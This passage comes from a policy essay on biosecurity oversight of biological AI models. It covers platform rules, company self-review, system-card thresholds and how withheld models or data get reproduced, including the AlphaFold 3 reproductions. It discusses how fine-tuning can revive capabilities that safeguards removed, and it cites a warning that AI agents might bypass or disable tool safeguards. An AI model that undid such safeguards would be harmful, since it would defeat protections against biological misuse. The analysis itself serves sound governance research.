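The low share is not necessarily alarming, because many of these models design drug molecules or predict harmless properties of proteins and may need no safeguard. The survey also counts only safeguards that developers documented. A more useful figure would be the share of risky models that have safeguards, which could be much higher than 1.4%.

Existing safeguards may not last on an open model. Epoch AI found that, among biology-specific models with safeguards, about two-thirds had techniques applied after training, such as teaching the model to refuse certain requests, and about a third had filtered training data. O'Brien and colleagues quote a finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's underlying capabilities in place, so further fine-tuning can revive capabilities that a developer seemed to have removed. Epoch AI warns that fine-tuning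 on the right data can also restore a capability that the developer left out of the original training. Both kinds of safeguard make misuse harder, but neither gives the developer control over copies of the model.

The same survey found that only 2.5% of the models, or about 30, had a documented risk assessment before release. Frontier language models made up 60% of those, which leaves about 12 biology-specific models out of more than 1,100. Funders and universities may have checked others without the papers mentioning it. But for many of these models, journal review may have been the first time anyone considered misuse, rather than a backstop to earlier checks.

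### What GitHub and Hugging Face prohibit

Journals can't control the copies, and GitHub, one of the sites that host them, has a rule against harmful content that would almost never apply to a biological AI model. The rule prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns causing "technical harms", which GitHub defines as overuse of computing resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service and loss of data. It applies only if the content had no dual-use purpose before the abuse, and GitHub explicitly permits dual-use material for security research. This is sensible for hacking tools, which defenders also need. But nearly every biological AI model has a legitimate use, so a moderator who was worried about one could almost never act on it under this rule.

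Hugging Face asks more of uploaders. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party record of the site's rules, users must act before uploading to reduce the risk that others will misuse their content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts. The restrictions that ConductAtlas quotes also cover malicious code, cryptocurrency mining and abuse of the site's own services. A protein design model doesn't fit any of these categories well. The duty to reduce risk before an upload also falls on the uploader, whose judgement we want somebody else to check.

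Hugging Face's *Moderation* tells users to report a repository that is already online by clicking a button, choosing a reason and describing the problem, which opens a public discussion. This is a poor way to report a biological hazard, because a virologist who noticed that a model was good at designing dangerous proteins would have to say so publicly on the page where anyone could download the model. They would do better to contact the company privately.

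Evidence from other kinds of content suggests that enforcement is weak. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) records that the campaign group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven generated fake nude images without the testers having to bypass any protection. Some of the images were of minors, although the site's policy bans sexual material involving minors. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reviewed accounts that had reposted Civitai's models and found them still active. A Hugging Face spokesperson told the outlet that its team is always working to identify content that breaks its guidelines, including content that users report. Any checks Hugging Face makes at upload didn't keep these tools off the site. A dangerous biological model would be much harder to spot, because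 a moderator can recognise a fake nude at a glance but would need a specialist to judge a protein model.

A site that hosts models can set rules for their use in biology. Biohub, a research organisation that offers biological models and datasets, has an *Acceptable Use Policy* that forbids users from reconstructing restricted biological agents or doing research related to biological weapons. Biohub can enforce this policy by cutting off people who run models on its servers, but it has to rely on the honesty of those who run downloaded copies on their own computers.

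Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face. It promised to keep the site open, according to The Next Web. A richer owner could pay for specialists to review new biological models, but there is no evidence yet that the purchase has changed how the site moderates them.

### Why wide copying may matter less than it seems

Several participants in the National Academies workshop pointed out that much of the code on GitHub is messy and hard to run. Good documentation and packaging take time and money. According to a RAND report, biological tools also generally require specialist expertise to operate successfully. If so, a count of public models greatly overstates the number that a would-be attacker could use.

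This reply is strong when applied to amateurs, but it may weaken over time. One skilled person can package a tool for everybody else, and someone who can't run a model today can keep the file until running it gets easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents that can already operate biological tools and laboratory equipment, and chat interfaces that let inexpert users run sophisticated software. It also notes that there is little research on how much these help, particularly for novices compared with people who have some expertise. The reply is weakest when applied to trained biologists with bad intentions, who could run many of these tools without help.

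The fine-tuning figures partly support the related argument that only a few well-maintained tools spread widely and the rest hardly matter, since ESM-2 alone accounts for 58 of the 253 descendants. People who monitor the field can therefore concentrate on a short list, but an editor has to decide before knowing which models will become popular. Popularity is also a poor guide to risk, because a widely used model may be harmless, while a model with only ten users is dangerous if one of them is trying to start an outbreak.

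The most important reply is that open tools do a great deal of good. Researchers use them to study disease, design drugs and develop vaccines. Anthony Gitter told the National Academies workshop that the move towards openness had helped biological AI advance quickly, and he wanted it to remain the default unless there was a very specific need for control. Even restrictions that developers choose carefully have drawbacks. Nick Sofroniew said that leaving viral sequences out of ESM3 preserved most of the model's usefulness but made it worse at predicting viral fitness, and so less useful to people working on vaccines. Valda Vinson worried that scientists with fewer resources could lose out if access depends on passing checks.

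I think the benefits of openness justify releasing most models openly. Jamie Yassif, who favours managed access for risky tools, told the workshop that most computational tools in biology do not present high risks. Restricting all of them to contain a few would do more harm than good. But the benefits of openness don't show that a particular dangerous model has to be available to everyone, because vaccine researchers could still use it if its developer shared it only with people it had checked.

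The hard cases are tools whose benefit and danger come from the same ability. If a model predicts how a virus could escape immunity, vaccine designers can use it to decide which variants to prepare for, and attackers can use it to choose which ones to make. Several of RAND's 13 Red tools are of this kind. An editor can't separate the two uses by cutting something from the paper.

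## Companies that release without a journal

Some developers post a model and its results on their own website without ever sending a paper to an editor. Anthony Gitter told the National Academies workshop that many people who build biological AI tools "don't care about publications and have completely sidestepped this entire process" (*Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results, Models, and Tools*, 2025). For their work, the factor *c*, the share that reaches a reviewing outlet, is zero. Any check before release, beyond what the law requires, is up to the developer.

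### Why a company may not need a journal

University researchers need to publish because employers and funders judge them partly on their papers, but a company can do without papers if customers pay for its products. The National Academies' *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (2025) records several workshop participants saying that industry researchers have limited incentives to publish in traditional journals and more freedom over what they release.

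Isomorphic Labs, a London drug discovery company spun off from Google DeepMind, is one example. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reports that the company's deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis could be worth billions of pounds. These partners can judge the software by how well it works on their own drug projects, so a referee's approval probably matters little to them. Investors don't seem to insist on journal publication either. When Isomorphic Labs announced $2.1 billion of new funding in May 2026, its press release cited results that the company had published itself three months earlier.

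Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has commercial reasons to publicise its biology work. It sells a research product called Claude Science to drug companies, and it presented its own drug discovery programme partly as a way to build credibility with those customers, R&D World reports.

Companies also avoid journals to protect their secrets, because journals expect authors to share data and code that would help competitors. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said the company has no plans to reveal the "secret sauce" behind its latest system.

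Companies still publish some of their work in journals. Journal articles described the AlphaFold systems in depth, and EvolutionaryScale published a paper on its protein model ESM3 in 2025. But a company can describe one model in a journal and keep the next one secret, so editors who have seen a developer's earlier work can't assume they will see its most capable work.

### Technical reports on closed models

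On February 10, 2026, Isomorphic announced IsoDDE, a drug design engine that predicts how drugs and antibodies attach to proteins. Isomorphic Labs (2026) claimed that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in a benchmark of molecules and binding sites unlike those in the training data. On a separate set of 334 antibody problems, the company reported that IsoDDE made 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, an open-source model.

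The company kept its model, IsoDDE, private. Its 27-page technical report gives the model's scores but very little information about how to achieve them. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who works on open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE a major advance but complained that "we know nothing of the details".

Isomorphic released *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026) without needing approval from a journal or preprint server. It put the report on its own website and, on the same day, deposited it in Zenodo, a general repository for research files. Jennifer Gibson told the National Academies workshop that her repository, Dryad, is the only general one that reviews what it publishes, so Zenodo probably didn't check the report for potential misuse.

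A referee would have had little to redact anyway, since the report contains almost no method and its benchmark scores show only that somebody has built a system this good. Jaderberg also said that Isomorphic has developed other versions of IsoDDE, some for partners, that use different data from the version in the report. Even a referee with full access to the reported version could have missed what the others can do.

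On June 30, 2025, Chai Discovery, an American company whose investors include OpenAI, announced Chai-2, a model that designs antibodies. The company published a technical report on its own site and offered early access to selected partners. A preprint with an identifier dated July 5 followed on bioRxiv. According to that preprint, *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate*, 16% of the designs worked, more than 100 times the rate of earlier computational methods.

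bioRxiv screened a paper on Chai-2 about five days after Chai had published its own technical report. If the screeners had refused the paper, the report would still have been online and Chai would still have decided who could use the model. The model's weights were unreleased at the time of screening, which would normally give a reviewer some influence, but the screeners had none because Chai's plan for the model didn't depend on the preprint.

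### General-purpose models and their system cards

Developers of general-purpose AI models usually release them with a system card, or model card, which describes the developer's tests of the model and the safeguards it has added. By late November 2026, OpenAI had released two models with such a card, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to thezvi's weekly newsletter *AI #196*. The developer publishes the card itself, so the model can go on sale without first going through a journal or preprint server.

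These models can now do some of the work of specialised biological tools. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that two of its models had designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives success rates above 20% across 15 targets, with individual targets ranging from 0% to 90%. Anthropic puts the typical rate in the field at 10 to 15%. The claim is the company's own, but two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

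Anthropic says its staff did little beyond writing the first prompt, which it published. If a journal had reviewed this work and found it dangerous, the editor could have cut the prompt from the paper. But people with access to the same models could write their own prompts, and only Anthropic could change how the models respond to them.

### The enzyme announcement

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic introduced a new biology laboratory and announced its first discovery. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company wrote that Claude found the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial system that scientists adapted to edit genes, so the comparison attracted attention.

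The scientists had asked Claude to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents examined more than 200,000 of them in 21 hours. The agents narrowed these to roughly 3,500 candidates and then to 20, according to Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*. One agent found a long series of repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in a virus that infects bacteria. Laboratory experiments showed that the virus copies the repeats into separate short RNAs. Nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it could edit genes.

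*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, appeared on Anthropic's own website, and all six authors work at the company. Goel calls it a preprint, which is accurate in that it came out before peer review, but Anthropic didn't need a preprint server's permission to publish it. No peer-reviewed journal had published the work, but Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement.

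Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had studied the same system for four years. The group hadn't published its findings, but it had used Claude for three years to help write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what his group typed into Claude. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work.

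Peer review might have improved the announcement without settling this dispute. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results were interesting but preliminary and didn't demonstrate gene editing. Referees could have asked for more experiments or more cautious claims. But Mestre's discovery wasn't in the literature, so they couldn't have found it there.

Nothing in the dispute suggests that the enzyme is dangerous, but the timing of criticism matters for work that is. At least one outside scientist saw the work early, since Anthropic's news release quoted Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, calling it "genuinely intriguing", according to Scripps News. But Mestre and Engelhart raised their doubts only after the claim was public. That is tolerable in a dispute over credit, because Anthropic could still acknowledge Mestre's work. If the paper had contained a dangerous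 method, criticism five days later would have been too late to keep the method private.

The dispute also bears on how journals screen manuscripts. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (2026), the editors of two medical journals, *JCI* and *JCI Insight*, cite the dispute while explaining why they forbid reviewers to use AI tools. They worry that an uploaded manuscript could end up in a model's training data. They apply the same ban to their own editors' assessments, even with a model that runs on a private computer. Under such a rule, a journal couldn't use a language model to look for misuse risks, as Sharma and colleagues did with bioRxiv papers. The worry about training data is weaker for a preprint server, which is about to make the manuscript public anyway.

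Anthropic did something similar in November 2026, when it reported that some bacteria and viruses can make vaults, hollow protein particles that biologists knew from animal and plant cells. The work was available only as a preprint, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults, had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier. A company can get excellent expert advice without a journal, but it chooses the expert itself.

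### What companies check before release

EvolutionaryScale has described its process for ESM3 in unusual detail. After its staff tested the model, outside experts considered whether it would make harm more likely or easier to cause, and whether its benefits to science and public health outweighed that risk.

The company then chose its safeguards from a set list: filtering out certain sequences, releasing the model in stages, restricting it to vetted partners, or keeping the weights and letting people send requests to it. For ESM3, it removed pathogen-related keywords and the viral sequences from the training data. Nick Sofroniew called this approach cautious and said the company would consider including such sequences in future models after consulting other experts.

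OpenAI and Anthropic compare their general-purpose models with thresholds, which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two for biology:

- A model reaches "High" if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then requires adequate safeguards before release.
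- A model reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a threat without human involvement. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too.

The developer still has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the evidence may not settle it. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of the model as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic said in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements could be true, but Anthropic set the threshold, ran the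 assessment and had a commercial interest in the answer.

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic disclosed less. In *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), published on July 16, they say they work out possible threats, test models against them, add safeguards and monitor use. The only model they name for these steps is Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. They say that trusted partners can use their models and agents, and that Isomorphic has a unit ready to use IsoDDE to design treatments in an outbreak. The statement gives no thresholds or test results, so a reader can't tell how either company assessed IsoDDE for misuse before announcing it five months earlier.

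### Company review against journal review

Company review has advantages that a journal would struggle to match. The developer can assess a model before training ends, test it on dangerous tasks and change it if the results are bad. If the model stays on the company's servers, staff can also monitor how people use it and cut off suspicious customers, whereas an editor has no further role after publication.

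Companies can also test AI agents and biological tools together. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers examine how agents choose and operate these tools over many steps, because an agent may be able to bypass or disable a safeguard built into a single tool.

The weakness of releasing without a journal is that the company judges its own product. EvolutionaryScale consulted outside experts but made the final decision itself. Journal referees have no stake in a product launch, but their independence is less valuable than it could be because journals have rarely used it to restrict dangerous work.

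Outsiders also struggle to learn from company review. When a company publishes only its conclusion, other scientists can't check whether the tests were difficult enough or whether the experts disagreed. Journals usually keep referees' reports confidential too, but readers at least get a paper with methods they can criticise. A company could disclose the design of its tests and the experts' main objections while withholding the dangerous details. EvolutionaryScale's account discloses some of this, but the bioresilience statement does not.

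Smaller developers may not be able to do this kind of review. Jamie Yassif told the National Academies workshop that independent academics and small startups can't afford to build systems for managed access. Girish Patangay said that even the well-funded Chan Zuckerberg Initiative had found it difficult to get guidance on releasing its models, and had turned to outside experts to help it develop a way to manage the risks.

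### When bypassing journals lowers the risk

A secret method spreads less than a published one, so a model that skips a journal is not always a failure of safety. Jaderberg hoped that the IsoDDE report would encourage rival teams, and Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, described IsoDDE's results as a new baseline to match and pass. But those teams have to work out the method for themselves, and until they succeed, few people outside Isomorphic and its partners can use anything as good.

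The share of work that bypasses journals is a poor measure of danger, because a model that skips review may also stay out of public hands. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers build 100 concerning models and never send 40 of them to a journal. If companies keep 30 of those 40 on their own servers, only 10 models that anyone can copy have escaped journal review. The other 60 go to outlets that normally expect authors to share data and code, so more than 10 of them could easily become public.

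Keeping the weights private helps most when few people can use the model. IsoDDE serves Isomorphic's scientists and its partners. A general-purpose model may have millions of users, and private weights stop them from copying it but not from asking it for help. For such a model, the company's safeguards matter much more than whether an editor has read a paper.

The most worrying developers are those who post the weights of a capable model on a website without testing it for misuse. Gitter's remark applies to them as well as to the large companies, and their models get neither journal nor preprint review.

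## Whether withheld details can be recovered

When an editor or a developer withholds something, outsiders may be able to replace it, in which case the restriction only delays them. This affects *h*, the share of noticed work whose sensitive part stays out of general reach. How long a restriction lasts depends largely on the kind of material withheld.

| Withheld material | What someone needs to replace it | What probably takes longest |
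| --- | --- | --- |
| Details of a result, such as a list of designs | The skill to repeat the study, with similar software and data | Acquiring the expertise |
| Code and weights | A description of the method, training data, programmers and computing power | Writing the software and training the model |
| Training data | The same data from another source, a model they can alter, and computing power | Preparing the data and training the model |
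| Unpublished laboratory measurements | A laboratory, biological material and trained staff | Doing the experiments |

An attacker who reproduces a model needs it to work well enough for only one purpose, while scientists want to match the original's accuracy across many tests. But a copy that scores well on average can still fail at that one purpose, so a successful reproduction doesn't prove that an attacker would get what they wanted.

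### Details of a result

In March 2022 the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a commentary by Fabio Urbina and colleagues on the misuse of AI models for drug discovery. Urbina's employer, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, had run a computer exercise for an arms control conference in which its software proposed highly toxic molecules. Although the exercise involved chemicals rather than organisms, the journal's editors faced the same choice as the editor of a worrying biology paper.

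The company later explained the decision in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*. The authors submitted the manuscript to *Nature Machine Intelligence* after *Science* triaged it. Publication then took many months and several rounds of comments. Although the authors had been careful not to share too many details, the journal and its reviewers asked them to redact much of what they had included. So at least one journal has had details cut from an AI paper over misuse concerns, which the microbiology society's journals had never done by early 2023.

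The authors withheld the molecules and part of the method, although people emailed to ask for the molecules. Their company had not licensed its software to anyone either.

According to the company, though, the exercise used datasets and software that anyone can get and didn't need an especially powerful computer. If so, withholding the list stops people from copying it but doesn't stop a skilled person from producing another, which could contain different molecules and be just as worrying.

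This may not be easy for most people. The researchers had spent decades using computers in drug research, and specialists tend to underestimate how hard their work is for others. They also wanted to alert their field, which gave them a reason to stress how accessible the technology was. They made none of the molecules and did not look into whether some of them could be made at all, so anyone who obtained the list would have had only untested computer predictions.

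Redaction could not hide the basic idea. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes the authors as saying that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us". Once the commentary was out, every reader knew that the exercise had worked. The editor could have prevented this only by refusing the commentary, which would also have kept it from the drug companies that the authors wanted to warn.

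According to King's College London, the researchers themselves recommended that developers control access to their models by letting the public query them through an online interface and sharing the code and data only on request. This protects more than redaction does, as long as nobody can rebuild the model from the published description.

### Code and weights

AlphaFold 3 shows how long that kind of protection can last. *Nature* published the paper on May 8, 2024, but Google DeepMind did not release the model's code or weights. Scientists could use the model only through a website, which allowed ten predictions a day and excluded many molecules that drug researchers care about.

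Quanta Magazine reports that, in DeepMind's own analysis, AlphaFold 3 was about 76% accurate at predicting how proteins and small molecules fit together, compared with 52% for the best alternative tools. Anyone who wanted to replace it had to close that gap of about 24 percentage points.

Within days, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues protested in a letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that other scientists couldn't test the paper's claims or build on them. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had refereed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. This is also a problem for misuse screening, because a referee can't examine what the software does without the code. Anthony Gitter, who described the routes for releasing models at the National Academies workshop a year later, co-wrote the letter.

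*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), saying that the journal weighs many factors, including biosecurity, when it decides on access to code. DeepMind instead said it wanted to balance researchers' access against its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI Protein Prediction Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*. A writer for Undark looked for a statement from DeepMind giving biosecurity as the reason and found none. The case is good evidence of how long withheld code stays unavailable, but it only weakly supports the claim that *Nature* restricted a model to prevent misuse.

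*Nature* published pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of the software that programmers have to turn into a working program. Skipper described this as a way to support reproducibility when the code isn't available. Wankowicz and colleagues complained that producing something close to the original would take months of effort. For biosecurity, that is an estimate of how long withholding the code would delay someone trying to recreate the software.

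After more than 500 people signed the letter, DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs promised to release the model for academic use within six months. The letter eventually drew more than 1,000 signatures, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. DeepMind released the code on November 11, 2024, for non-commercial use only, and gave the weights only to academic scientists who applied for them. Tom (2024), on a University of California, San Francisco mailing list, put the wait for approval at two or three days.

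Other groups had started building their own versions by then:

| Release | Date | Time since the paper | How close to AlphaFold 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelixFold3 | August 2024 | Under 4 months | Its developers reported comparable accuracy on common types of molecule |
| DeepMind's own code | November 11, 2024 | 6 months | The original, with weights on application |
| OpenFold3-preview | October 28, 2025 | Over 17 months | Meant to match the original exactly |
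| Protenix-v1 | By March 2, 2026 | Under 22 months | Reportedly better on several benchmarks |

HelixFold3, described in *Technical Report of HelixFold3 for Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (2024), is the most informative of the three reproductions. It came out before DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code, so its developers had to work without it. They ran the comparison with AlphaFold 3 themselves, but the speed of the reproduction is still striking.

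The later two are weaker evidence on whether details can be recovered from a paper alone, because their developers could have consulted DeepMind's code. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* covers the launch of OpenFold3, a project that Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University leads with partners. Drug Discovery Online (2025) quotes the project's description of its model as "aiming to be a bitwise reproduction", meaning that it would match DeepMind's model down to the last digit. That goal is much stricter than similar accuracy, which may be part of the reason the model took so long. It is still only a goal, and the developers called this version a preview.

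Protenix-v1 comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *ByteDance's Protenix-v1 Beats AlphaFold3* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that the model outperforms AlphaFold 3 on several benchmarks and that anyone can download its code and weights under a permissive licence. Intelligibberish is a small website, so its claim about accuracy is weak evidence. If the claim is right, less than two years after the AlphaFold 3 paper the public could download a better model than the one DeepMind had withheld.

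DeepMind still controls its own weights. Scientists can get them for certain non-commercial purposes "at Google DeepMind's sole discretion", according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. This control has kept the weights restricted but has mostly failed to restrict the capability. Measuring *h* by whether a file has leaked would therefore give the wrong answer here.

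### Why AlphaFold 3 was an easy case

Several things made AlphaFold 3 unusually easy to replace. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, was open, so other groups already had working software to adapt. Much of AlphaFold 3's training data came from public databases of protein structures, and its paper explained the method in detail. By contrast, Isomorphic's technical report on IsoDDE contains almost no information about the method, so a rival would have to discover it independently.

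Demand was also very high. Drug companies couldn't use DeepMind's version commercially, and some supported open alternatives. Woody Sherman of the drug developer Psivant Therapeutics, for example, chairs OpenFold's executive committee, according to Science News. A model that predicts the properties of one family of viruses would attract far fewer programmers and much less money, so years might pass before anyone tried to reproduce it.

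Cost can also prevent a reproduction. Wankowicz and colleagues warned that training such models was becoming too expensive for universities. HelixFold3 came from Baidu and Protenix from ByteDance, both large Chinese technology companies. An individual attacker probably couldn't match their resources but might not need to, because once a company has rebuilt a model and posted the weights, anyone can download them.

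The record also leaves out most failures, because teams that give up usually publish nothing. Four months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how fast a strong team can replace a famous, well-described model, but a poor estimate for the average model.

### Training data

Some developers release the weights but train the model without the most worrying data. EvolutionaryScale did this with ESM3, and some of the viral sequences it left out came from select agents. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The exclusion doesn't cover viruses that infect only bacteria.

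Developers leave data out of training to make a model worse at dangerous tasks, and both ESM3 and Evo 2 did get worse. Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues cited the two models in a February 2026 article in *Science* as evidence that biological AI depends heavily on its training data. According to the summary in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), ESM3 performed "substantially worse" on virus-related tasks without viral protein data, and Evo 2 declined in a similar way. This matches what Nick Sofroniew told the National Academies workshop about ESM3.

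Neither account gives the size of the drop, and people could describe very different drops as substantial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full model ranks the effects of viral mutations correctly 80% of the time and that guessing would get 50%. A filtered model that scores 75% has lost only a sixth of the full model's advantage over guessing, whereas one that scores 52% has lost nearly all of it.

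A fair test would also compare the filtered model with one that differs only in having seen the viral data. An older or smaller model would differ in other ways too, so comparing against it wouldn't isolate the effect of the missing data. Developers rarely want to pay to train a large model twice, especially when they consider the second version dangerous.

Virus sequences that scientists have already published remain in public databases after a developer filters them out of a training set. Later work has found that this exclusion is partly reversible, so how well it works depends on whether outsiders have the model's weights and can retrain it.

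This makes data exclusion a better precaution for closed models than for open ones, although developers of open models need it more. It still has some value for an open model. A casual user who downloads ESM3 gets a tool that is weak on viruses, and improving it takes expertise, computing power and a deliberate decision. A journal could at least record whether the authors tested how easily someone could undo the exclusion, but it shouldn't print the details of the test.

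### Coding agents

Much of the effort of replacing a withheld model goes into software. Someone has to read the paper, write the code, prepare the data and fix many small errors before training can begin. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, can do some of this work, so they could shorten recovery even if they contributed no new biology.

The Frontier Model Forum warned in its July 2026 brief that frontier AI systems "may increasingly be capable of approximating aspects of restricted tool functionality". They could draw on scientific papers, documentation, benchmark datasets and open-source software, all of which are usually public. The Forum also expects that such systems may help people find an alternative to a restricted tool, which would save them from having to rebuild it.

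The Frontier Model Forum cites a RAND assessment from June 2026 in which AI agents could already do initial tasks in choosing and operating several biological tools. Operating an existing tool is much easier than building a missing one, so the result doesn't show that an agent could have produced HelixFold3 from the AlphaFold 3 paper. The brief recommends that developers test whether agents can build such tools from published papers. Until developers publish those tests, the claim that agents will make restricted tools easy to replace is plausible but unproven.

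The warning is more credible because the Forum's members build these agents, know them well, and have little commercial reason to exaggerate this danger. But the members also decide what to disclose about their own tests, so outsiders may not find out quickly if the danger becomes real.

Even very good agents would not speed up every step. Let A be the time that goes into work that agents can accelerate, k the factor by which they speed it up, and B the time for everything else. The total is then

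T = A/k + B

Suppose a skilled team needs 12 months to reproduce a model, with 8 spent on software and data preparation and 4 on training and testing. If agents make the software and data work four times as fast, the total falls to 6 months. If they make it a hundred times as fast, the total is still just over 4 months. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how agents could halve the time a restriction on weights stays effective without bringing it close to zero.

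Now suppose the missing material is a set of laboratory measurements, and only 1 of the 12 months goes into software. The same fourfold speedup cuts the total only to 11.25 months. Agents would therefore weaken restrictions on code and weights much more than restrictions on laboratory data, at least until automated laboratories can also run the experiments.

Coding agents also change which parts of a paper an editor should worry about. When a journal agrees to publish without the code, it normally asks for a fuller description of the method, as *Nature* did with the pseudocode. That description is meant to help honest scientists rebuild the software, but an agent can follow it too. Withholding a dangerous model's weights while publishing complete instructions for building it mostly just delays others from recreating it, and the length of the delay depends on how good coding agents are at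 the time.

### Why recovery can fail

Someone who rebuilds a model has to test whether it works. The HelixFold3 team could compare its model's predictions with known protein structures, which are public and harmless. But Wankowicz and colleagues doubted that even a careful reimplementation of AlphaFold 3 could be fully validated while access to the original remained so limited. An attacker trying to restore a model's ability to make predictions about dangerous viruses would have a harder time, because they could not tell good predictions from bad ones without reliable measurements to check them against.

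Those measurements are often the scarcest ingredient. Databases hold huge numbers of viral genome sequences, but functional data show what a change in a sequence does, for example whether it makes the virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity. Researchers have to get these data by experiment, often in a laboratory with strict containment, because computation cannot predict the results with certainty.

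Two recent proposals treat functional data as especially sensitive. In January 2026, Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello of the Nuclear Threat Initiative sorted biological AI tools into four levels of risk in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*. Their example of a tool at the highest level is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with functional data. Their example at the lowest level is a model that predicts which proteins interact. In their *Science* article, Bloomfield and colleagues propose controls on new virology data, above all functional data, and would leave most biological data open.

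The focus on new data makes sense because nobody can recall measurements that are already public. Editors also have some influence over new data that they lack over public sequences or released model weights. Until a virology laboratory shares its measurements, the only copies may be on its own computers, and an editor who arranges managed access to them is restricting something that outsiders can't easily get elsewhere.

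But withholding measurements is most harmful during an outbreak, when vaccine developers need to know quickly what a new mutation does. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this conflict, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*. In an emergency, a system that takes weeks to approve a user could do more harm than releasing the data would.

Researchers can sometimes replace withheld laboratory results, too. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups worked in different countries and with different strains of bird flu, and each found its own list of mutations. If editors had permanently withheld one group's list, the other group would still have had its own. A restriction on new measurements is effective only until another well-equipped laboratory does similar experiments, and a state weapons programme could do them without telling anyone.

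## What journals change through norms and prestige

The strongest case for publication-stage review depends on authors changing their work in advance because they expect the review. Withholding details is a weaker safeguard because outsiders can often replace what an editor withholds.

### How a late check could have an early effect

Academic biologists need publications, preferably in prestigious journals, to get jobs, grants and promotions, so a journal can set conditions that authors will meet even if they would rather not. Authors can read these conditions long before they submit, and they have to meet any condition about how the research is done while they are doing it. Suppose a journal accepts papers on biological AI models only from groups that assessed the risk of misuse before training. A group that hopes to publish there would have to do the assessment by then, although the editor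 might not see it for another year.

Even a modest effect on authors' plans could matter more than the papers that review stops. In the earlier example, 10% of concerning work got past the other checks and review stopped 4.5% of that, so 9.55% got out. Suppose a fifth of the authors behind the missed work had made it safe because they expected review. If review stopped the same share of the rest, only 7.64% would get out. The one-fifth figure is invented for illustration.

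Whether authors respond depends on what they stand to lose. Let V be the value to an author of publishing in a particular journal, N the value of the next best outlet, C the cost of complying with the journal's rule, and p the chance that the journal notices a breach and refuses the paper. An author who breaks the rule saves C but risks losing the difference between the two outlets, so complying pays if

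p × (V − N) > C

If V is 10, N is 6 and C is 1, the author does better by complying as long as the journal catches more than a quarter of breaches. If N is 9, even perfect checking isn't enough, because the author can lose at most 1, which only equals C. Some authors will also comply because they think the rule is right, which the formula leaves out.

Authors also have to know that the rule exists. Only a minority of journals have had a written dual-use policy, so most authors have had no specific rule to anticipate.

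### Registering clinical trials

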